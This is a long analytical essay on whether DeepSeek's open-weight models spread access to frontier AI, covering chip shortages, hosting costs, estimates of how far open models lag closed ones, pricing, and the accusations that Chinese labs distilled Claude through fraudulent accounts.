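Liang's view of secrecy also conflicts with Liu's fear that Anthropic will hold the most advanced AI forever. That is unlikely if closed companies can keep an advantage only for a short time. But if secrecy can preserve Anthropic's lead, DeepSeek gives up something valuable every time it publishes. Liang and Liu can both be right only if secrecy fails *because* some companies publish work that followers can learn from. That may be true, and it would make DeepSeek's releases more important than Liang suggested.

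### Gao Xi and the race against time

Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, gave the most recent explanation at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published DeepInfer to bring AGI closer. Gao said AI developers are competing against "the passing time" and not against one another. He said anyone who finds a cheaper way to train models or a better model design should publish it at once so that others can test and use it. He argued that AGI would bring medical breakthroughs and other benefits to everybody, so people would not care which company had built it.

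Liu cared very much which company built it. Gao's argument works only if the winner shares the benefits, or if governments and competitors make it do so. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that.

The two arguments also favour different kinds of openness. A published method helps everyone who trains models, but it helps those with the most chips most. If a new technique cuts the compute needed to train a model by a fifth, each chip does the work of 1.25 chips. A company with 10,000 chips gains the equivalent of 2,500 more, while a company with a million gains the equivalent of 250,000. Gao would be content with this, since AGI would arrive sooner. Liu should worry about it, because Anthropic and OpenAI can use DeepSeek's methods while keeping their own methods secret.

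Publishing the parameters suits his purpose better because it gives a hospital or a small business a model it could never have trained, while a closed company that has a stronger model gains little.

Liu Dayiheng, who heads the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, echoed the engineer's concern about price more clearly in Wuzhen. Liu said that open models can prevent the monopoly prices that closed ones might bring.

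### What DeepSeek gains when it is short of chips

High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work. It had completed a computer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, for around 1 billion yuan. Liang talked to venture capitalists in 2023, but they wanted products they could sell soon, and he wanted to do research. A year later he said he had no plans to raise money in the short term and that his real problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips. The company acknowledged owning only the 10,000 A100s. When R1 came out, Dylan Patel, an American chip analyst, guessed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation. DeepSeek did not confirm this.

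The shortage was still visible in 2026. DeepSeek couldn't offer V4-Pro to most customers in April, and it later limited each customer to 500 simultaneous requests on that model, compared with 2,500 on V4-Flash. In August it introduced peak prices to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to its change log. Its attempt to retire V4-Pro is also consistent with a shortage, since generating a token with V4-Pro takes about three times as much computation as with V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek had also adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips.

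Giving away a model costs a company in this position much less than it seems to. Suppose DeepSeek has enough chips for 100 customers and 150 want to buy. It has to turn 50 away whether or not the model is open. If it is open, those 50 can buy it from another seller, get used to it and build products around it, and DeepSeek loses no sales. If DeepSeek had chips for 200 customers, each of those 50 buying elsewhere would lose it $27 a month on the $30 job, if the estimated margin is right.

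DeepSeek also gets free engineering work by releasing its models openly. Outside engineers adapted vLLM to run V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and by late October they had written special kernels for several AMD chips. DeepSeek can use these improvements too, and they make its models attractive to customers who don't own Nvidia hardware. The launch announcement for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* invited anyone planning to run the model on 2,000 graphics processors to get in touch, so the company evidently sees a business in helping large users run the model themselves.

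Cheap open models also put pressure on competitors' prices. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 8% on the day V4.1-Flash appeared, according to Bloomberg's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026). Both companies are Chinese and also release open-weight models, so the first companies hurt were not the ones Liu distrusted.

None of this proves that Liang's stated reasons are false. He talked about openness, low prices and monopoly in 2023, before DeepSeek had a large model to sell. But as long as the company is short of chips and behind the leaders, it would act the same way out of idealism or self-interest, so its behaviour can't show which matters more. DeepInfer is the best evidence of idealism because it helps other sellers undercut DeepSeek, though DeepSeek loses little business this way while its own chips are busy.

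### Where Liu and his employer could part

Liu wants everyone to have frontier AI openly and cheaply, whether or not that benefits DeepSeek. The company's interest could diverge from his if it obtained enough chips to serve all its customers, because every rival seller would then take business from it. It could also diverge if DeepSeek took the lead, because the company would then be giving away a model that nobody else could match, while a company that is behind gives away one no better than what customers can already buy elsewhere.

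Safety concerns could separate them even sooner. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release a model's parameters, described in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). For each model, the company assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It judges each area separately and tests the model without its online service's filters, because people who download the model can run it without those filters.

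If the model is weaker in these areas than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may release it. If it is as strong or stronger, DeepSeek's staff must analyse the risks further, reduce them and obtain approval. If it reaches the global frontier in any of the areas, the company will publish the parameters only with documented evidence that the model stays safely below its red lines. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights.

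Liang attached no such conditions to his promise in 2024. The conditions would most affect the models on which Liu's argument depends, since only a model near the frontier could free people from the trap he described. DeepSeek also assesses its online service separately from downloads, so it could sell access to such a model online without releasing the parameters. Its customers would then depend on DeepSeek as Claude's customers depend on Anthropic.

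## What can open weights spread, and what stays concentrated?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who sells the model, who changes it and how long people use it, but keeps its chips, data and staff. Open weights can therefore break a monopoly over one model without changing who can build the next one.

### Competition among sellers

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model without asking its developer. If one seller charges $2 for tokens that cost 50 cents to produce, another can charge $1.50 and still make a profit. Sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the running cost. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, writes that the cost of renting chips limited R1's price for this reason. The cloud company Vultr offers DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hardware its customers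 choose and owes DeepSeek no fee under the MIT licence.

Large sellers, however, have an advantage in running costs. On Nvidia's B200 chips, V4-Pro costs 6.5 cents per million tokens when the system handles about 2,668 requests at once, and 79 cents at about 31, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. Some of the difference pays for speed, because each user gets faster answers when fewer share the chips. But a seller with few customers bears the higher cost even if those customers would accept slower answers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) adds that small companies can't copy the large-scale improvements on leading firms' platforms. DeepSeek has since helped them with the software by publishing DeepInfer, but they still need enough customers to keep their chips busy. Competition may therefore leave a handful of large hosts.

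### Leaving a closed supplier

An open model can also restrain a closed supplier's prices even if no customers switch. The hypothetical programming job in the comparison of DeepSeek's prices cost $1,500 a month on Claude Opus 5 and $30 on V4.1-Flash. If a company spent $5,000 on moving to V4.1-Flash and then $500 a month on correcting the model's extra mistakes, it would save $970 a month and recover the cost of moving in just over five months. To keep this customer in the long run, Anthropic would have to charge little more than $530 a month or offer something else worth the difference.

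Taboga lists reasons why switching AI providers is hard. Users can't easily take their past conversations with them. Companies have connected tools such as Claude Code to their own software, given those tools permissions, and written tests around one model's behaviour. A bank or hospital may also need a supplier it can hold liable, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. Large savings can still outweigh these obstacles. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

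Closed companies also restrain one another, because a customer can leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Open weights matter most to people both companies refuse to serve, and would matter to everyone if the closed companies stopped competing.

### Adapting and studying a model

By mid-2025, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Many of these are probably minor variants, but none of their makers had to pay for the original training. Chinese companies that had only built apps, such as Meituan and Bilibili, began training their own models once strong reasoning was available cheaply.

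Adapting a model can also reduce dependence on a chip maker. vLLM's setup guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash* describes a converted version of V4-Flash running on eight of Huawei's Ascend chips. If the model were closed, only its owner or the owner's partners could have converted it.

Researchers can also look inside an open model, and some can do so without buying hardware. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that gives researchers access to open-weight models. Their findings may help other developers catch up, though they also help the leading developers.

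### Keeping a released version

Once many people have copies of a model, its developer cannot take it back. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* still explains how to run the April preview of V4-Pro, so that people can reproduce earlier results.

A saved copy of a model quickly becomes outdated, though. The April preview scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a programming test, and the finished August version, which had the same basic structure, scored 62.7. A company that had stayed with the preview would still have had a working model in August, but one far behind the finished version.

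Tan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models is explicitly revocable, while the MIT licence has no revocation clause. But no licence on an existing model obliges the developer to publish the next one.

### What a download leaves out

Training that successor costs far more than most users can pay. Even universities, which produced much of the research behind frontier models, can hardly access the most advanced systems, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026).

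Serving a model to many people also takes chips. Taboga recounts that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, and within days paused new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand.

Data are harder to spread than they look. Every company that runs a model can collect its users' questions, corrections and signs of satisfaction, and use them to improve the next version. When thirty companies sell the same open model, each collects data only from its own customers, and Tan and colleagues worry that the data end up stuck in separate databases.

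Copying a rival's model through distillation can recover some of this advantage. Taboga explains why it works less well for long tasks. If a copy departs from its teacher's behaviour with probability *ε* at each step, the chance of at least one departure in *T* independent steps is

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵀ

If the copy has a 1% chance (*ε*) of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. After a departure, the copy is in a situation that its teacher never showed it, and one mistake can lead to others. A model trained by practice and reward has trained on the results of its own mistakes and learned to recover from them. A copy could also train this way, but that takes compute. Taboga regards the lasting value of private data as an open question.

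Open weights also don't supply the skilled staff needed to fit the model to the available chips, keep it running and repair it when it fails. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes advantages in compute, data and talent as compounding, because better models bring in users and money, which pays for more chips and researchers.

### The critique of openness

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) restates their argument that even the most open models do not let people take part meaningfully in AI while a few firms control the compute for training and running them. Widder co-wrote both papers, so the second extends an argument he helped make.

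Tan and colleagues call open weights alone "inert", because most people lack the compute and engineering to use them. They compare open weights to a free library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a guide, and the guide decides who gets to read. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) want lawmakers to examine each layer of AI separately, from compute to labour, instead of sorting AI into open and closed. They warn that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power.

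Lee and colleagues tested whether people escape this dependence by running models on their own machines. They studied 7,681 code changes accepted into llama.cpp, a free program for running models this way, from March 2023 to March 2026. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes at first and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took on more of the work. Companies that make models contributed little, and the owner of a typical model family had made none of the changes needed to run it. Nvidia's engineers, by contrast, were making about half the changes to Vulkan support, the part of the program meant to work with any maker's graphics chips. Some of their additions worked only on Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 the core team became employees of Hugging Face, the site from which most users download models.

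These findings show who does the work and who can steer it, but not that anyone has lost access. The code is still under the MIT licence, so if Hugging Face made it worse, others could copy it and maintain their own version. They would need enough skilled people to do so, however, and Lee and colleagues found that such people increasingly work for companies.

People often reply that the shortage of compute will pass, as early scarcity tends to with expensive technologies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds partial support for this view in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. It also considers open weights one of the main routes to AI for poorer countries that cannot train their own models. But the 280-fold fall is for a fixed level of ability, and people who compete with users of the newest models need a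 level that keeps rising.

The median rental price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Part of the rise may come from changes in which chips and sellers the index covers. Rents for chips introduced between 2020 and 2023 rose less, from $1.35 to $1.60.

Taboga answers the critique by arguing that open weights move profits around the industry without eliminating them. When free software such as Linux spread in the 1990s, established companies feared that their profits would vanish. Instead, many earned money from support, databases and later cloud computing, and Microsoft now sells Linux services itself. A company that controls a bottleneck gains when the products its customers need alongside its own become cheaper.

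This should only partly reassure Liu. If free models take profits from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies he distrusts become weaker, but the money may go to the cloud companies and Nvidia, which already hold most of the resources. Open weights could reduce the danger of a single company owning the best AI while strengthening the few companies that own the chips.

### Who can run DeepSeek's models?

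A model's size in memory gives a first idea of who can run it. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro take up 800 gigabytes, and the 284 billion of V4-Flash take up 142. The real files are larger because DeepSeek stores some parameters at 8 bits. V4.1-Flash exceeds its estimate by the most, mainly because it also has tables with 196 billion parameters outside its main body. The table combines the vLLM guides to the two V4 models and to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* with rental prices from *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?*, published in July by Hyperbolic, which rents out chips.

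| Model | Size at 4 bits per parameter | Actual size | Hardware that can run it | Approximate rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 142 GB | 160–167 GB | Four H200 chips, or two DGX Spark desktop computers | $18 for the H200s |
| V4.1-Flash | 276 GB | 511 GB | Four H200 chips, with the tables in ordinary memory | $18 |
| V4-Pro | 800 GB | 865–893 GB | A server with eight H200 chips | $48–50 |

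Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have 1,128 gigabytes in total. Loading the finished V4-Pro leaves about 235 of those for working memory. The cloud company CoreWeave rents such a server for $50.44 an hour, which comes to about $37,000 a month or $442,000 a year if it runs continuously. The consultancy IntuitionLabs puts the purchase price at $320,000 to $420,000, so buying can cost less than renting for a year, before electricity, cooling and staff. A hospital group or a university could afford this, but most households and small businesses could not.

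A keen amateur can run V4-Flash on two DGX Sparks, which are small Nvidia computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each. A participant in the thread *DeepSeek V4 Flash* on Nvidia's user forum reported that such a setup had enough spare memory for four conversations of 200,000 tokens each.

Few people need to run the model themselves, because they can buy tokens from a company that shares its chips among many customers. Renting four H200s around the clock costs about $12,800 a month, while the hypothetical programming job costs $30 a month from DeepSeek. A business would need more than 400 jobs of that size to justify the rent on price alone. It would more likely run the model itself for secrecy or to protect against losing access.

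### Same weights, different AI

One person may get much better answers than another from the same model by spending more on inference. The model can run for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) concludes that if extra inference becomes the main way to improve AI, open weights will matter somewhat less and richer users will get more capable AI. At the time, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference compute.

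A simple calculation shows where money helps. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and the user can check whether an answer is right, for instance by running a program's tests.

| Attempts | Hard problem (1% per attempt) | Medium problem (10% per attempt) | Easy problem (90% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
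| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Someone who can pay for a hundred attempts will usually solve the hard problem, which someone who can pay for only one will almost never solve. The extra attempts make little difference on the easy problem. Real attempts often repeat the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller than in the table. For an essay or a medical judgement, there may also be no quick way to test which answer is right. Ord notes that gains often level off after compute has increased by a few factors of ten.

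Accuracy levels off as thinking effort rises, which helps people with less money. Users of V4.1-Flash can set its thinking effort from 1 to 100. DeepSeek's engineers report that settings of 60 to 80 give most of the accuracy of the highest setting with well under half the tokens, so on many tasks a user with half the budget loses little accuracy.

The trap from Liu's essay is less severe when both people have the same weights. In the earlier example, Ana earned four times as much as Ben, so she can buy four times as much inference. Suppose Ben's AI raises his income by 15% a year, and each doubling of inference adds 1.5 percentage points, so Ana's income rises by 18%. After ten years, she earns a little over five times as much as he does. When Ben had only a weak AI, the gap grew to twenty times. If each doubling added 5 points instead of 1.5, she would earn nine times as much after ten years.

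In this example, open release therefore weakens the trap considerably but doesn't remove it. Nobody can refuse to sell Ben the model or charge him a monopoly price for it, and he can save his heaviest use for the problems that matter most, but he still can't buy as much compute as Ana. Liu wanted everyone to have the strongest AI. If the strongest AI is a model plus a large amount of compute, publishing the model isn't enough to achieve that.

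Heavy inference also makes chips scarcer. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks, and Ben has to bid against richer users for those chips.

However, inference can help open models catch up with closed ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that a smaller model can, within limits, match a larger one by using more compute to answer. A group of hospitals with a good budget could use this technique to get close to frontier results from an open-weight model, but it also widens the gap between users who can afford the extra compute and those who can't.

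### Remedies for the other layers

Antitrust action can target the ties between companies. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025 it dropped that demand and asked only for advance notice of future AI investments. A sale would have given Google less reason to hold back in competing with Anthropic, but Anthropic would still have needed Google's chips.

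A legal duty to grant access can cover data. In September 2025 the judge in the same case, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google must share search data under the EU's Digital Markets Act, including whether AI chatbot providers qualify. A similar duty for models could require Anthropic to sell access to Claude to every customer on equal terms. This would protect customers from being refused, but they would have no copy of the model and would still lose access if a government ordered Anthropic to cut them off.

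Lee and colleagues propose requiring companies that release models to make them compatible with the programs people use to run them. This would shift that work from volunteers to the companies whose models benefit from it.

Public funding for compute can widen access to chips. Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for running and adapting open models, not just training them. Their examples include IndiaAI and the American National AI Research Resource pilot, through which governments obtain compute or models from private suppliers, and Empire AI, a shared project in New York State. They also cite proposals for an "Airbus for AI", in which several countries would develop AI together. According to Taboga, some Chinese authorities already give companies vouchers that lower the cost of compute.

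At IntuitionLabs' prices, $100 million would buy about 240 to 310 servers with eight H200s each. Each server could run a copy of V4-Pro, which would help universities and public hospitals. But together they would have at most about 2,500 chips, compared with the 200,000 in Colossus in early 2025. The budget could therefore pay for wide access to an existing model, but not for training a frontier one. Critics also expect public projects to be slow and open to capture by private interests. Tan and colleagues accept the risk, citing GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as evidence that well-run public institutions can succeed. They acknowledge that companies such as Meta would gain if the public paid to run their open models, and the same would be true of DeepSeek.

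## Have open models weakened the leading firms so far?

Open-weight models have given customers cheaper alternatives to Claude and GPT, but they haven't stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from growing. Anthropic's annualized revenue was less than $9 billion in November 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it was more than $65 billion by August 2026, although DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released much stronger open models in the meantime. Anthropic might have earned more without these competitors, so its growth alone doesn't show that they had no effect.

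### Who uses open models?

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. It also excluded models more than a year old from its popularity comparisons, because automatic programs keep fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM's routine software tests repeatedly download a small model called OPT-125M.

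Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. They have since lost much of that share. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek alone had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6%, so the two made up more than four-fifths of China's share.

More than half of the downloads were of models published by individuals and online groups without a clear nationality. Many of these publishers repackage other people's models, for instance to fit on a home computer, so the national figures understate how much of the use is of models that originally came from a few developers. Downloads have also shifted toward less transparent models. The share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

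The American companies lost ground in these download figures only with models they had given away. Nobody can download Claude, so the figures don't measure whether its customers have left. They also count a hosting company that serves a million people the same as a student who downloads a model and never opens it, and they leave out everyone who uses DeepSeek through its app.

Tokens are a better measure of actual use. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* found OpenRouter's users and choice of models too limited to represent the market. The figures also favour models that people can't easily buy elsewhere. For example, they don't include a bank's use of Claude if it buys directly from Anthropic.

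Neither measure reflects the value of the work. Cloutier and colleagues write that despite the excitement about R1 in January 2025, nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think that changed in the summer of 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. If so, open models have been serious competitors for only a few months.

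### How many months behind are they?

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by counting back to the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

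The standard for "significantly better" favors open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these versions. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model that was already five months old. But the plausible ranges for the two scores, roughly 148–159 and 151–161, overlap so much that K2.6 may have been just as good.

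CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Its method comes from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

so its chance is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI's staff chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, and then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

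In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro had matched closed models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of questions. On public tests of mathematics and science, V4-Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5, partly because both were close to full marks. On the two tests whose questions weren't public, V4-Pro scored 46% and 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 78%. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead, but it had committed to its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

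The lag also varies with the kind of work. In July tests by the ranking site Arena, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other software that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on results like these. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a test in which the two government institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

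The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with older Claude models. GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months before it on short hacking tasks, but only one released seven months before it on long simulated attacks. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a general index. The table also includes Epoch AI's older general estimate and two estimates listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

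| Source | Date of estimate | What the tests covered | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five areas, V4-Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
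| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of open models' general lag rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over five months. The British institute's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for earlier open models to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking is at the upper end of that 4–7 month range.

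The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Its index also can't cover models that closed companies haven't released. But Liu feared that Anthropic would keep the most advanced AI forever, and on all these measures open models caught up within a year with what Anthropic was selling.

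### Why the same lag could matter more

How far the best open model trails the frontier in ability depends on both its lag in months and how fast the frontier improves. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so the frontier had gained roughly 460 points in those eight months. The table keeps the lag at eight months and varies how fast the frontier improves, using a difficult task that the open model solves 5% of the time.

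| Speed of progress | Frontier model's lead | Frontier model's success rate on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 230 points | 17% |
| As measured | 460 points | 43% |
| Twice as fast | 920 points | 91% |

At the highest speed, the frontier model can do the task reliably, while the open model almost always fails. Amodei thought AI progress had already sped up drastically by summer 2026. If he was right, a steady lag of a few months would put users of open models at a growing disadvantage.

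The lag could change, though. If AI made research twice as fast at every company, a follower could make the same progress in half the time. The lag would then shrink to four months, and the difference in ability would stay at 460 points. But open developers have fewer chips for running AI researchers, so they may speed up less than the leaders.

The speed hardly matters for work that a model already does well. A model that can sort a shop's invoices correctly will still do so after a better one appears. The disadvantage grows in new and difficult work, where Liu thought people needed the strongest AI to get ahead.

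### Do closed companies charge less because of them?

Customers could save a lot by switching to open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites two studies, by Nagle and Yue and by Demirer and colleagues, which found that these models were available for 70–90% less than equally capable closed ones.

CAISI found smaller savings because it compared V4-Pro with the closed competitor closest to it in price, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It added up the cost of tasks that both models solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and it cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. Customers can therefore already buy V4-Pro's level of ability from a closed company at a similar price.

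The discount also seems smaller for open models near the frontier. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best widely available model until June, and ranked above it on Arena's text leaderboard.

Many customers stay with closed models despite the price, perhaps with good reason. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more useful in general than open models with similar test scores, in ways the tests don't capture well. As in the earlier price comparison, the time spent correcting a cheaper model's extra mistakes can cancel out the savings.

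It is harder to show that open models made companies with closed models cut their prices. The best candidate is OpenAI's 80% price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, because Luna competes directly with DeepSeek's cheap models. But Luna also competes with small models from Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run it. DeepSeek raised its own prices in August, so open models haven't pushed prices steadily down.

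Stock prices provide little evidence of whether open models have weakened the leading firms. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, and the shares that fell that day belonged to other open-weight developers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* examines US government bonds instead. Between late 2022 and 2025, bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the weeks around a typical closed release and rose by about as much around an open one. Investors seem to have treated the two as different kinds of economic news. But bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they can't show whether AI companies' profits suffered.

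### Did open developers copy Claude?

Open models are a weaker check on Anthropic and OpenAI if they depend on those companies' work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that because it doesn't sell to China, the companies had gone through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each one it closed.

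Anthropic attributed only a little over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, compared with more than 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which a new model could learn to imitate. It used others to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that a model in training could be rewarded for good ones. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had collected harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

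If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, 150,000 of them would total 750 million tokens, less than 0.002% of the 45 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash. They could be more valuable than other text of the same length, because the last stages of training use far less text and a strong model's worked solutions are especially useful there. Even so, DeepSeek can't have built a whole model from so little material.

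These are allegations. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers through technical data about their requests, but it didn't publish the data, so outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it supports export controls on chips and argued in the same post that fast Chinese progress didn't mean the controls were failing, because the progress depended partly on American models. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

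OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around the company's access limits to collect its models' answers.

The accusations grew over the year. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's AI. Researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence, and some pointed to the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The Decoder thought K3's poor results at hacking fitted the accusation, but a model trained on other skills would get the same results even without distillation.

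On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation. CyberScoop reports that the agencies considered it a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI.

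China's commerce ministry replied the next day, five days before Liu's essay. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate and says leading companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to competitors distilling its models through false accounts and in violation of its terms.

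### Can a follower be a check on the leader?

A company that relies on distillation has to wait until the leader releases a stronger model, and then needs time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. It can shorten that time. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its requests to that model within 24 hours. But a follower can't collect answers from a model that the leader uses only internally.

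This would be a serious problem for the hope in Liu's follow-up note that open companies would build the most powerful AI first. Their progress would also depend on how well the leader could prevent distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios predicted that models built on distillation would not keep up as companies got better at detecting it. If he is right, the lag will grow as Anthropic and OpenAI learn to block distillation.

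Distillation can't explain everything open developers have achieved, though. A developer can learn from Claude's answers how it solves a problem, but can't learn from them the memory savings and fast kernels that make DeepSeek's models cheap to run. DeepSeek could depend on American companies for some of its models' abilities and still have lower costs than they do.

A follower can also hold down prices without catching up, as in the earlier example of a company that could move from Claude to V4.1-Flash. Suppose the best closed model does $1,000 worth of work a month for a company, and an open model that costs $100 to run does $900 worth. The company gains $800 from using the open model, so it will pay at most $200 for the closed one. This limit is the same wherever the open model got its abilities.

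The size of the open model's lag affects how much a closed seller can charge. If the company's work is so difficult that the open model does only $400 worth of it, the gain falls to $300, and the closed seller can charge up to $700. An open model that lags behind therefore protects customers with ordinary work much better than those who need abilities that appeared in the last few months. This limits the power of closed companies but falls short of the equal access to frontier AI that Liu wanted.

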